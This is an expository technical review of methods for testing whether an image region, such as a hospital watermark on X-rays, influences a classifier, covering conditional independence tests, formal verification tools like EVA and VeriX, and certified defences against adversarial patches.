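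An experiment with photographs of faces shows how hard the data null is to test. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) repeats a published study of whether a facial region, such as the eyes, helps predict a person's age when the rest of the face is visible. A neural network (the regressor) learns to predict age from faces with that region masked. The test checks whether the regressor's errors are still related to the full face. If they are, the masked region seems to contain additional information about age.

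With a regressor pretrained on ImageNet, the p-values stayed above 5%, which suggested that the masked regions were not critical for estimating age. When He and colleagues trained the same network from random starting values, it predicted age less accurately and the p-values dropped for all the regions. The faces and ages were the same, so the change came from the regressor.

A weak regressor causes false positives because it leaves visible evidence unused. If it fails to learn that lines around the mouth indicate age, its errors will be related to those lines. The lines also appear in the full face, so the test will wrongly attribute the relationship to the masked eyes. In simulations with 200 training points, 200 test points and an intended false positive rate of 5%, He and colleagues found false positives in 21% of runs when all the relationships involved the same variable, and in 10%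 when they involved separate ones.

Even with a good regressor, the large p-values do not prove that the data null is true, because a large p-value never proves a null hypothesis. If the data null is true for the eyes, this means only that the rest of the face provides the same information about average age as the whole face. An age classifier could still rely heavily on the eyes, and checking this would require replacing the eyes and running that classifier.

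He and colleagues also cite a proof by Shah and Peters (2020) that no test can solve this problem in general. If a test keeps false positives below 5% for every continuous distribution in which the data null is true, its chance of detecting a real dependence is also at most 5%. This is because two measurements could both depend on the thirtieth decimal place of a third. They would look related even after accounting for the third measurement, unless the analyst knew to check that digit.

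The proof does not apply if one knows how the feature's values depend on everything else. An auditor who tests a classifier with replacements from a chosen source knows this exactly. However, the result then describes contents from that source, which may differ from those of real radiographs.

### Five meanings of "irrelevant"

Raskutti and colleagues divide claims of irrelevance further. Take a watermark on chest X-rays from two hospitals with very different pneumonia rates. Suppose that the watermark identifies the hospital, and that the image texture outside the watermark identifies it equally well. Their nulls then give different answers:

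| Null | The watermark is irrelevant if … | Is it irrelevant here? |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | pneumonia is equally common whatever the watermark shows | No, the hospitals' rates differ. |
| Conditional (the data null) | it adds no information about pneumonia once the rest of the image is known | Yes, the texture already identifies the hospital. |
| Risk | the best model of a given type predicts equally well without it | That depends on the type of model. |
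| Causal | changing it would not change whether the patient has pneumonia | Yes. |
| Functional (the model null) | changing it would not change this classifier's output | Only running the classifier can tell. |

The global functional null is the claim that a feature has no influence in any context, with a tolerance of zero. Raskutti and colleagues also define a local version, in which the output does not depend on the feature anywhere near the given input, and a pointwise version, in which the gradient at that input is zero. The pointwise version is very weak. For handwritten zeros that a network classified with high confidence, the gradients were close to zero across the image because the network's output had levelled off, yet integrated gradients still gave many pixels large scores.

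Raskutti and colleagues prove that the functional and conditional nulls coincide if the label is an exact, sufficiently smooth function of the features and the context never fully determines the feature in question. Medical labels do not meet the first condition, because two patients with nearly identical X-rays can have different diagnoses. Using the classifier's own output as the label can meet it. A conditional test is then a test of the model, but Burns and colleagues object that exact independence is nearly always false for a network.

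The risk and conditional nulls agree if the models under consideration are flexible enough and the error measure reflects the whole distribution of the label. Squared error reflects only the label's average. A linear model is not flexible enough if, for example, one feature is the square of another and the label equals that square. The squared feature adds no information, but a linear model needs it because the model cannot square the other feature.

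The marginal and causal nulls are equivalent if the feature's value is assigned at random. Hospitals do not assign watermarks at random, so in the table the marginal null is false and the causal null is true. If an auditor pastes randomly chosen watermarks onto X-rays, any association between the watermark and the classifier's output is an effect of the watermark.

The absence of an association is weaker evidence. Suppose each of two regions independently has a one-half probability of carrying a mark, and a classifier responds when exactly one of them does. Each region's content is then unrelated to the output on its own, but determines the output once the other region's content is known. Raskutti and colleagues use this case to show that the marginal null does not imply the conditional null, even for independent features. If the features are independent, the conditional null does imply the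 marginal null.

They also compared common methods on ten kinds of simulated data. In one, the output depended on three pairs of nearly identical features. A method that drops one feature and retrains the model gave almost no importance to any of the six, because the retrained model could use the other feature in the pair instead. Integrated gradients, which is applied to a fixed function, gave high importance to all six. Both results are correct, but only the second is relevant to someone auditing a finished classifier.

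### Knockoffs as a source of replacements

Statisticians developed knockoffs, which are artificial copies of all the features in a dataset, to test the data null. Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of originals and knockoffs unchanged, and the knockoffs must contain no information about the label beyond that in the original features.

The first condition would be valuable for images. An in-filling network usually fits one replacement to a given context, whereas valid knockoffs would let an auditor replace any combination of regions and still have images that follow the same distribution as real ones. The classifier would not be reacting to unnatural images, even when most of the image had changed. But constructing knockoffs requires an accurate model of how all the regions of an image vary together. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the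 in-fills in their one-draw test are valid knockoffs only if the regions are independent.

The same condition can also hide influence. Suppose regions A and B always match in real images: both carry a mark or neither does. Replacing A with its knockoff must preserve this match, so the knockoff must be identical to A. The replacement then never changes the image, and the test cannot detect A's influence on the classifier. This is appropriate for the data null, since A adds no information beyond what B provides. To test the model null, the auditor has to create the mismatched images that knockoffs rule out.

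To select features, the user computes an importance score for each feature and subtracts the score of its knockoff. For a feature that satisfies the data null, the difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, and Burns and colleagues base their threshold rule on this property. In Raskutti and colleagues' simulations, knockoffs gave low importance to features that were closely correlated with the label but added no information, and did so more reliably with larger samples.

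The guarantee limits the average share of false discoveries among the selected features, but not how many influential features the procedure misses. A procedure that selects nothing has a false discovery rate of zero, however many influential features it misses.

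## Verified bounds over every possible change

Sampling can put an upper limit on how often content from a chosen source changes the output, but it can miss rare content that changes it. Verification software instead takes a whole set of altered images, such as all those that differ from the original only in the watermark, and calculates limits that the output cannot cross for any image in the set. If those limits rule out every other label, no change to the watermark can change the label while the rest of the image stays the same. The software needs the network's weights, and the calculation gets harder as the network grows.

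### Pushing ranges through a network

A typical layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies the ReLU function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero. The simplest form of verification, interval bound propagation, gives each pixel a range instead of a single value. It computes the smallest and largest values that each unit in the first layer can take, uses these as the input ranges for the second layer, and continues to the output.

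Take a small network with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, which can each have any value from 0 to 1. Its margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of the only other class:

margin = m − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5 × ReLU(x₂)

The label stays the same as long as the margin is above zero. The ranges follow in three steps:

1. x₁ − x₂ is between −1 and 1, and x₂ is between 0 and 1.
2. After the ReLU, both are between 0 and 1.
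3. The margin is therefore between m − 1.5 and m.

If m is 2, the margin is at least 0.5, so no values of the two pixels can flip the label. If m is 1.2, the lower limit is −0.3 and the proof fails. The label still cannot flip, because the margin's true minimum is 0.2, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The limit is too low because it is calculated as if both ReLU terms could reach their maximum together, but the first does so only when x₂ is 0 and the second only when x₂ is 1.

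This kind of verification is sound but incomplete. A proof holds for every image in the set, but failing to find one is no evidence that the pixels have influence.

More careful methods track how the terms depend on each other. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Replacing the first ReLU with this line bounds the sum of the two terms above by 0.5x₁ + 0.5, because x₂ cancels out. The sum is then at most 1 and the margin at least 0.2, which is its exact minimum. Splitting the range of x₂ at 0.25 and 0.5 also proves the margin is positive, since the simple ranges then give lower bounds of 0.075, 0.2 and 0.2 on the three pieces.

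For larger networks, linear bounds are usually somewhat wider than the true range of outputs, and splitting the problem can require an enormous number of pieces. Exact solvers exist for ReLU networks, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case.

### EVA and adversarial overlap

In *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022) used such limits to build an attribution method called EVA. They describe it as the first explanation method guaranteed to search its entire set of changes, whereas LIME can try only a tiny share of the possible masks.

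EVA is based on a quantity they call adversarial overlap:

overlap = the largest value of (score of another class − score of the predicted class) over all allowed changes.

If the overlap is below zero, no allowed change flips the label. Its exact value is too hard to calculate, so EVA uses an upper bound, which is the highest upper limit among the other classes minus the lower limit of the predicted class. A region's attribution score is the drop in this bound when the region keeps its original content:

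EVA(r) = bound with all pixels free − bound with r held fixed.

Suppose that both pixels in the small network are 0.5 in the original image and can change by up to 0.5, so that each still ranges from 0 to 1. With m = 1.2, the simple ranges and the exact calculation give:

| Held fixed | Upper bound on the overlap | True overlap |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| x₁ | −0.20 | −0.70 |
| x₂ | −0.45 | −0.45 |

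The bounds give x₁ a score of 0.50 and x₂ a score of 0.75. The true values give scores of 0.50 and 0.25, which reverses the ranking. The guarantee covers the search but not the attribution scores, because the difference between two proven upper bounds does not bound the difference between the true values.

Fel and colleagues divided each image into a 12-by-12 grid and compared EVA with ten other methods. They used handwritten digits (MNIST), the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and ImageNet. The digit classifier had five fully connected layers, and the CIFAR-10 classifier had three convolutional layers and an accuracy of 75%. For both, each pixel could change by up to 0.5, half the full range if pixel values run from 0 to 1. They also built a version that estimates the overlap from random samples:

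| Test | EVA | Sampled version | Best of the ten others |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, deletion score (lower is better) | 0.089 | 0.101 | 0.185 |
| MNIST, fidelity (higher is better) | 0.428 | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| CIFAR-10, deletion score | 0.164 | 0.184 | 0.171 |
| CIFAR-10, fidelity | 0.352 | 0.397 | 0.157 |

Fidelity, like Sensitivity-n, measures how well attribution correlates with the drop in the class score over random sets of pixels. The sampled version came close to EVA and had better fidelity on CIFAR-10, so much of the improvement over older methods seems to come from the overlap measure rather than the proof. However, the sampled version took about 11 times as long as EVA on MNIST and 15 times as long on CIFAR-10. None of these tests checks whether regions with low EVA scores lack influence.

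The tightness of the bounds depended heavily on the verification method. On MNIST with all pixels free, the average upper bound on the overlap was 4.58 with simple ranges and 1.55 with the best combination of methods. Since both bound the same true average, at least 3.03 of the 4.58 was slack. Tighter bounds also improved the benchmark results, raising fidelity from 0.222 to 0.428.

The guarantee does not hold for ImageNet. The VGG-16 network was too large for the tighter methods, so Fel and colleagues sampled altered images, recorded the range of activity in the second-to-last layer and passed only those ranges through the rest of the network. A sample can miss extreme values, so the true range may be wider. On this larger network, 100 explanations took 6,454 seconds, compared with 1,215 for RISE.

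Fel reports in his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), that attribution methods were of little use to real users in complex cases, though they were sufficient for identifying biases in simpler ones. A hospital watermark may be one of the simpler cases, but an auditor needs a different calculation from EVA's to show that it has no influence.

### From ranking regions to clearing one

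EVA holds the region fixed and lets everything else change. To show that a region cannot flip the label, one has to let only the region change and prove that the overlap stays below zero, since two classes tie at exactly zero. This takes one run of the same software. In the small network, holding x₁ fixed leaves only x₂ free. EVA uses the resulting bound of −0.20 in the score for x₁, but the bound also proves that x₂ alone cannot flip the label.

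The two calculations can give opposite answers. Take again the classifier whose score is 0.95 if region A or region B carries a mark and 0.05 otherwise, and let the other class have one minus that score. Suppose that the allowed changes include adding and removing marks, and that the bounds are exact:

| Image | Region | EVA score | Overlap when only this region changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both marked | A or B | 1.80 | −0.90 |
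| A and B both marked | C | 0 | −0.90 |
| neither marked | A or B | 0 | 0.90 |
| neither marked | C | 0 | −0.90 |

In the first image, A gets a high EVA score although no change to A alone flips the label. In the second image, pasting a mark into A is enough to flip the label, but A scores zero because holding it fixed makes no difference when the worst change can use B instead.

Fel and colleagues prove that a region scores exactly zero if the nearest label-changing alteration doesn't involve it, provided that only one such alteration exists at that distance. The second image has at least two, so it doesn't meet this condition. Even when the condition holds, a zero shows only that the nearest alteration doesn't involve the region, and a larger one might.

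Proving that the score stays the same, and not just the label, requires the lower and upper limits on the output to both be within the tolerance of the original. With m = 1.2 and only x₂ free, the original margin is 0.95 and the true range is 0.70 to 0.95, which meets a tolerance of 0.3. The simple ranges give 0.20 to 1.20, which proves that the label holds but not that the margin stays within the tolerance. If the output is a single probability, one can calculate the limits on the log odds and convert them, since probability always increases with log odds.

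Proving that a region has no influence in any context is harder still. The software has to compare two copies of the network that receive the same context but different contents in the region, and bound the difference between their outputs. Calculating each copy's range separately fails even for a network that outputs x₁, the context, and ignores x₂, the region. Each copy can output anything from 0 to 1, so the separate ranges only limit the difference to between −1 and 1. To prove that the difference is zero, the software must use the fact that both copies receive the same x₁, which cancels when one output is subtracted from the other. Such cancellations are harder to track in a deep network.

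An auditor can settle for a limited set of contexts, such as all images within a small distance of a given radiograph. Existing tools can already do this for the label. If they prove that the label stays the same when every pixel changes by up to 1%, then no change of up to 1% to the watermark changes the label in any of those nearby images.

### Sufficient sets proven against every change to the rest

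The software can look for as many pixels as possible that jointly have no effect on the label, instead of testing one region. The remaining pixels are then sufficient in the logicians' sense, meaning that they determine the label for every value of the other pixels, not just for one masking value.

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, built a tool that does this for changes of limited size. They call a set of pixels irrelevant if

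|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ for every image x′ that differs from x only in those pixels, each by at most ε.

Here ε is the radius of the allowed changes and δ is the tolerance. For classifiers, the label must stay the same. VeriX goes through the pixels one at a time, starting with those whose replacement affects the score least. It lets each pixel vary together with all the pixels it has already declared irrelevant. If a solver proves that the label cannot change, VeriX declares that pixel irrelevant too. Otherwise the pixel stays in the explanation, and an exact solver supplies an image in which the label changes.

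This proves that, within the radius, the irrelevant pixels together have no influence on the label in this context. Testing each pixel separately would miss joint effects such as that of A and B.

The pixels kept in the explanation may also have no influence on their own. If regions A and B both carry the mark, VeriX labels the first one it examines as irrelevant and keeps the other.

On MNIST, explanations averaged 181 of the 784 pixels when VeriX checked the least sensitive pixels first, and 294 when it checked them in random order. Many of those 181 pixels lie in the black background. For a handwritten 2, some pixels on the left and in the middle must stay black, because turning them white could make the digit a 0 or a 3. Masking them with black can't reveal this influence, because they are already black.

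Wu and colleagues also used VeriX on a network that estimates how far an aircraft is from the centre of a taxiway. Because the output is a distance, the proof shows that the estimate stays within a tolerance. The explanations included an area at the bottom of the image with no centreline, presumably because a line appearing there would change the estimate.

VeriX shows only that an irrelevant pixel lies outside one minimal sufficient set, whereas a logically irrelevant feature lies outside all of them. When A and B both carry the mark, each of them is a minimal sufficient set by itself, so only C is logically irrelevant. Proving this means showing that every sufficient set containing C stays sufficient when C is removed. A 784-pixel image has 2^784 sets of pixels, although a clever solver need not check each one. An auditor who only wants to know whether C has any influence in this context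 needs a single proof, in which C varies and the rest of the image stays fixed.

### Faster proofs and sampled anchors

Most recent work aims to make these proofs faster. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) presents VeriX+, which tests batches of pixels by repeatedly splitting the remaining ones in half. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) shrink the network by merging units that behave similarly, and widen the output ranges to allow for the error this introduces. A set sufficient for the smaller network is then sufficient for the original. If the proof fails, the software tests the counterexample on the original network. If the label does not change there, it splits some of the merged units and tries again.

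This reduced the average time per image from 208 to 122 seconds on MNIST, from 1,838 to 1,181 on CIFAR-10, and from 23,504 to 10,235 on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. Each small GTSRB image still took almost three hours on average.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) avoids testing the pixels in sequence by calculating a linear upper bound on the overlap, in which each pixel has a maximum contribution. It can free any set of pixels whose maximum contributions together leave the bound at or below zero. In the two-pixel network with m = 1.2, the bound is 0.5x₁ − 0.7. This is −0.45 for the original image, x₁ can add at most 0.25, and x₂ can add nothing. The total is at most −0.20, so both pixels can vary at once.

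If the bound is already above zero before any pixel contributes, the method cannot free any pixels, even irrelevant ones. Boumazouza and colleagues say they produced the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. They describe the freed pixels as certified to have no influence on the decision, but this holds only for the label and only for changes within the chosen radius.

Anchors, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses sampling instead of verification. It looks for segments of an image that almost always preserve the label when other content fills the rest. Bassan and colleagues found that 25% of its sets were provably sufficient on MNIST, 3% on CIFAR-10 and 17% on GTSRB. Anchors was far faster, taking about a second or less per image.

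Wu and colleagues tested Anchors by pasting its segments onto other images from the same collection. They counted an explanation as robust only if the label survived every time:

| Backgrounds tried | MNIST explanations that held | GTSRB explanations that held |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 72% |
| 100 | 52% | 23% |
| 500 | 40% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 15% |

On one background, the classifier labeled the segments that explained a "keep right" sign as "yield" with 99.92% confidence. Anchors can still have met its own target despite these results, since it guarantees only that the label will almost always stay the same. But the few failures disprove any claim that the label stays the same whatever the rest of the image contains.

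Verification can also make SHAP values exact. *Verified SHAP* (2026) presents the first use of ideas from network verification to do this, with proven bounds on the values. A near-zero value then has no sampling error, but the region may still influence the output, because a SHAP value is an average in which effects can cancel.

### How much the proofs cover

A proof covers only changes within the chosen radius. Wu and colleagues set the radius to 5% of the pixel range for MNIST and 0.5% for GTSRB. On a scale of 0 to 255, that is about 13 levels for MNIST and just over one for GTSRB. A proof at the GTSRB radius therefore does not cover replacing a black pixel with grey.

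A small radius also makes more pixels irrelevant. For one handwritten zero, Wu and colleagues found that every pixel was irrelevant at a radius of 1%. At 5%, some pixels had to stay fixed. At 100%, where a pixel can take any value, only part of the image was still irrelevant. The result at 100% is the most useful for claiming that a region has no influence, but it comes from a simple digit and a small network.

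Loose bounds also limit the proofs. When Wu and colleagues replaced their exact solver with a faster, incomplete one, the average MNIST explanation grew from 181 to 331 pixels. The classifier was the same, so about 150 pixels per image stayed in the explanation only because the faster solver proved less. On GTSRB, where the radius was smaller, the explanations grew from 357 to 385 pixels. With either solver, a check that runs out of time also leaves its pixel in the explanation.

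Bounds are easier to prove for changes to a small region than for changes to the whole image, because most pixels stay fixed and fewer units have uncertain inputs. An auditor may therefore be able to prove a bound over every possible content of a watermark, even in a network too large for proofs about the whole image. The slack in the bounds still tends to grow from layer to layer. Boumazouza and colleagues note that for tasks as complex as ImageNet, even networks trained for robustness may have provably safe areas of only a few pixels.

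The set of allowed changes also contains unrealistic patterns. This is harmless if the proof succeeds, since a proof about all patterns covers the realistic ones. If an exact solver finds a pattern that flips the label, the auditor has to check whether it is plausible, unless the set was restricted to plausible markers beforehand. One simple restriction is to fix the marker's shape and let only its brightness and contrast vary. This leaves two free numbers instead of hundreds, but the proof then covers only that shape.

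### Certificates against patches

Research on adversarial patches comes closest to a guarantee for an arbitrary watermark. These patches are small stickers or printed patterns designed to change a classifier's output. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) makes the usual assumptions that the attacker can replace one rectangle of known size, anywhere in the image, with any content. Its ImageNet tests allow patches covering 1%, 2% and 3% of the pixels. A 16-by-16 watermark covers only 0.5% of a 224-by-224 image, so it would fit within any of these patches.

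The best-known defence, PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022, uses masks large enough that at least one of them covers the patch wherever it is. To certify an image, the software applies every pair of masks and checks that the classifier gives the correct label each time. The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. Some mask hides the patch completely. Under that mask, the attacked image is identical to the clean one and gets the correct label.
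2. Suppose another mask leaves the patch visible and gives a wrong label. The defence tests this label by adding each of the other masks in turn.
3. One of these hides the patch, so the correct label returns. The defence rejects the wrong label because it did not survive every second mask.

The certificate covers every possible content and position of the patch without testing any of them, because the masks remove the patch. For the same reason, it applies only to the classifier combined with the defence. The classifier alone may respond strongly to a patch in a certified image. An auditor therefore learns little about whether an existing classifier uses a watermark, but a hospital could adopt the defence to prevent the watermark's influence. If the watermark's position is known, always blanking out that region is simpler and removes the watermark's influence in every context.

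*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) gives recent rates for GTSRB with patches covering 2.4% of the image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the system classifies correctly and for which it can prove that no patch changes the label:

| Network | Certified, normal training | Certified, training with masks | Accuracy under an actual attack, normal training | Accuracy under an actual attack, training with masks |
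|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide CNN | 1.7% | 53.5% | 72.8% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.8% | 60.0% | 74.6% | 85.7% |

The normally trained networks had almost no certified images because they misclassified pictures with masks on them. With the defence, they still classified about three quarters of the attacked images correctly, so a missing certificate is weak evidence that a patch would succeed. However, these attacks targeted the undefended network, and attacks designed against the defence might do better. The tests used 2,000 images and ran the classifier 666 times on each, which matches 36 masks applied singly and in every pair.

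CertMask needs only one round of masks, and Lyu and colleagues report certified accuracy up to 13.4% higher than PatchCleanser's. It places the masks so that exactly k of them hide any given patch. If the predictions disagree and one class appears exactly k times, CertMask returns that class, on the reasoning that it comes from the k images where a mask hides the patch. This rule seems to need a further assumption, because a patch could also cause the same wrong prediction on exactly k of the other masked images.

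Larger patches are harder to certify. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) compares defences that detect patches and reports that one defence's certified accuracy fell sharply as patch size increased. All these certificates also assume a single patch. If two marks in different corners were each sufficient for the same label, the masks would have to cover both.

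### Certificates for the heat map

A certified heat map can show that a pixel's "not important" label is stable under random noise, which is easy to confuse with a proof that the pixel has no influence. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) certify individual pixels as "important" or "not important" for any attribution method. They label the highest-scoring K% of pixels important and the rest not important. Then they add random noise to the image 100 times, recalculate the map each time and count how often each pixel keeps its label. They certify a pixel's label if they can conclude with high confidence that the pixel would keep it in more than 75% of noisy copies, and otherwise they abstain.

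The certificate guarantees that the pixel's label on this smoothed map stays the same when the image changes slightly, but it does not cover how the classifier's output responds when the pixel changes. For example, a map that always marked the bottom right corner as unimportant would receive a certificate for that corner every time, whatever the classifier did.

When Anani and colleagues calculated maps at the last spatial layer of a ResNet-18, two gradient-based methods had some of the highest shares of certified pixels. But both produced nearly constant grid patterns, and in a test with four photographs arranged in a grid, they located the right one no better than chance.

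The label "not important" is also relative. If K is 50, half the pixels are not important by definition, even if the classifier responds to all of them. The guarantee covers changes with a total size of 0.10, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly over a 16-by-16 colour watermark, each value can change by less than one grey level out of 255. Replacing the watermark with another hospital's would far exceed that limit, and might change even the label "not important".
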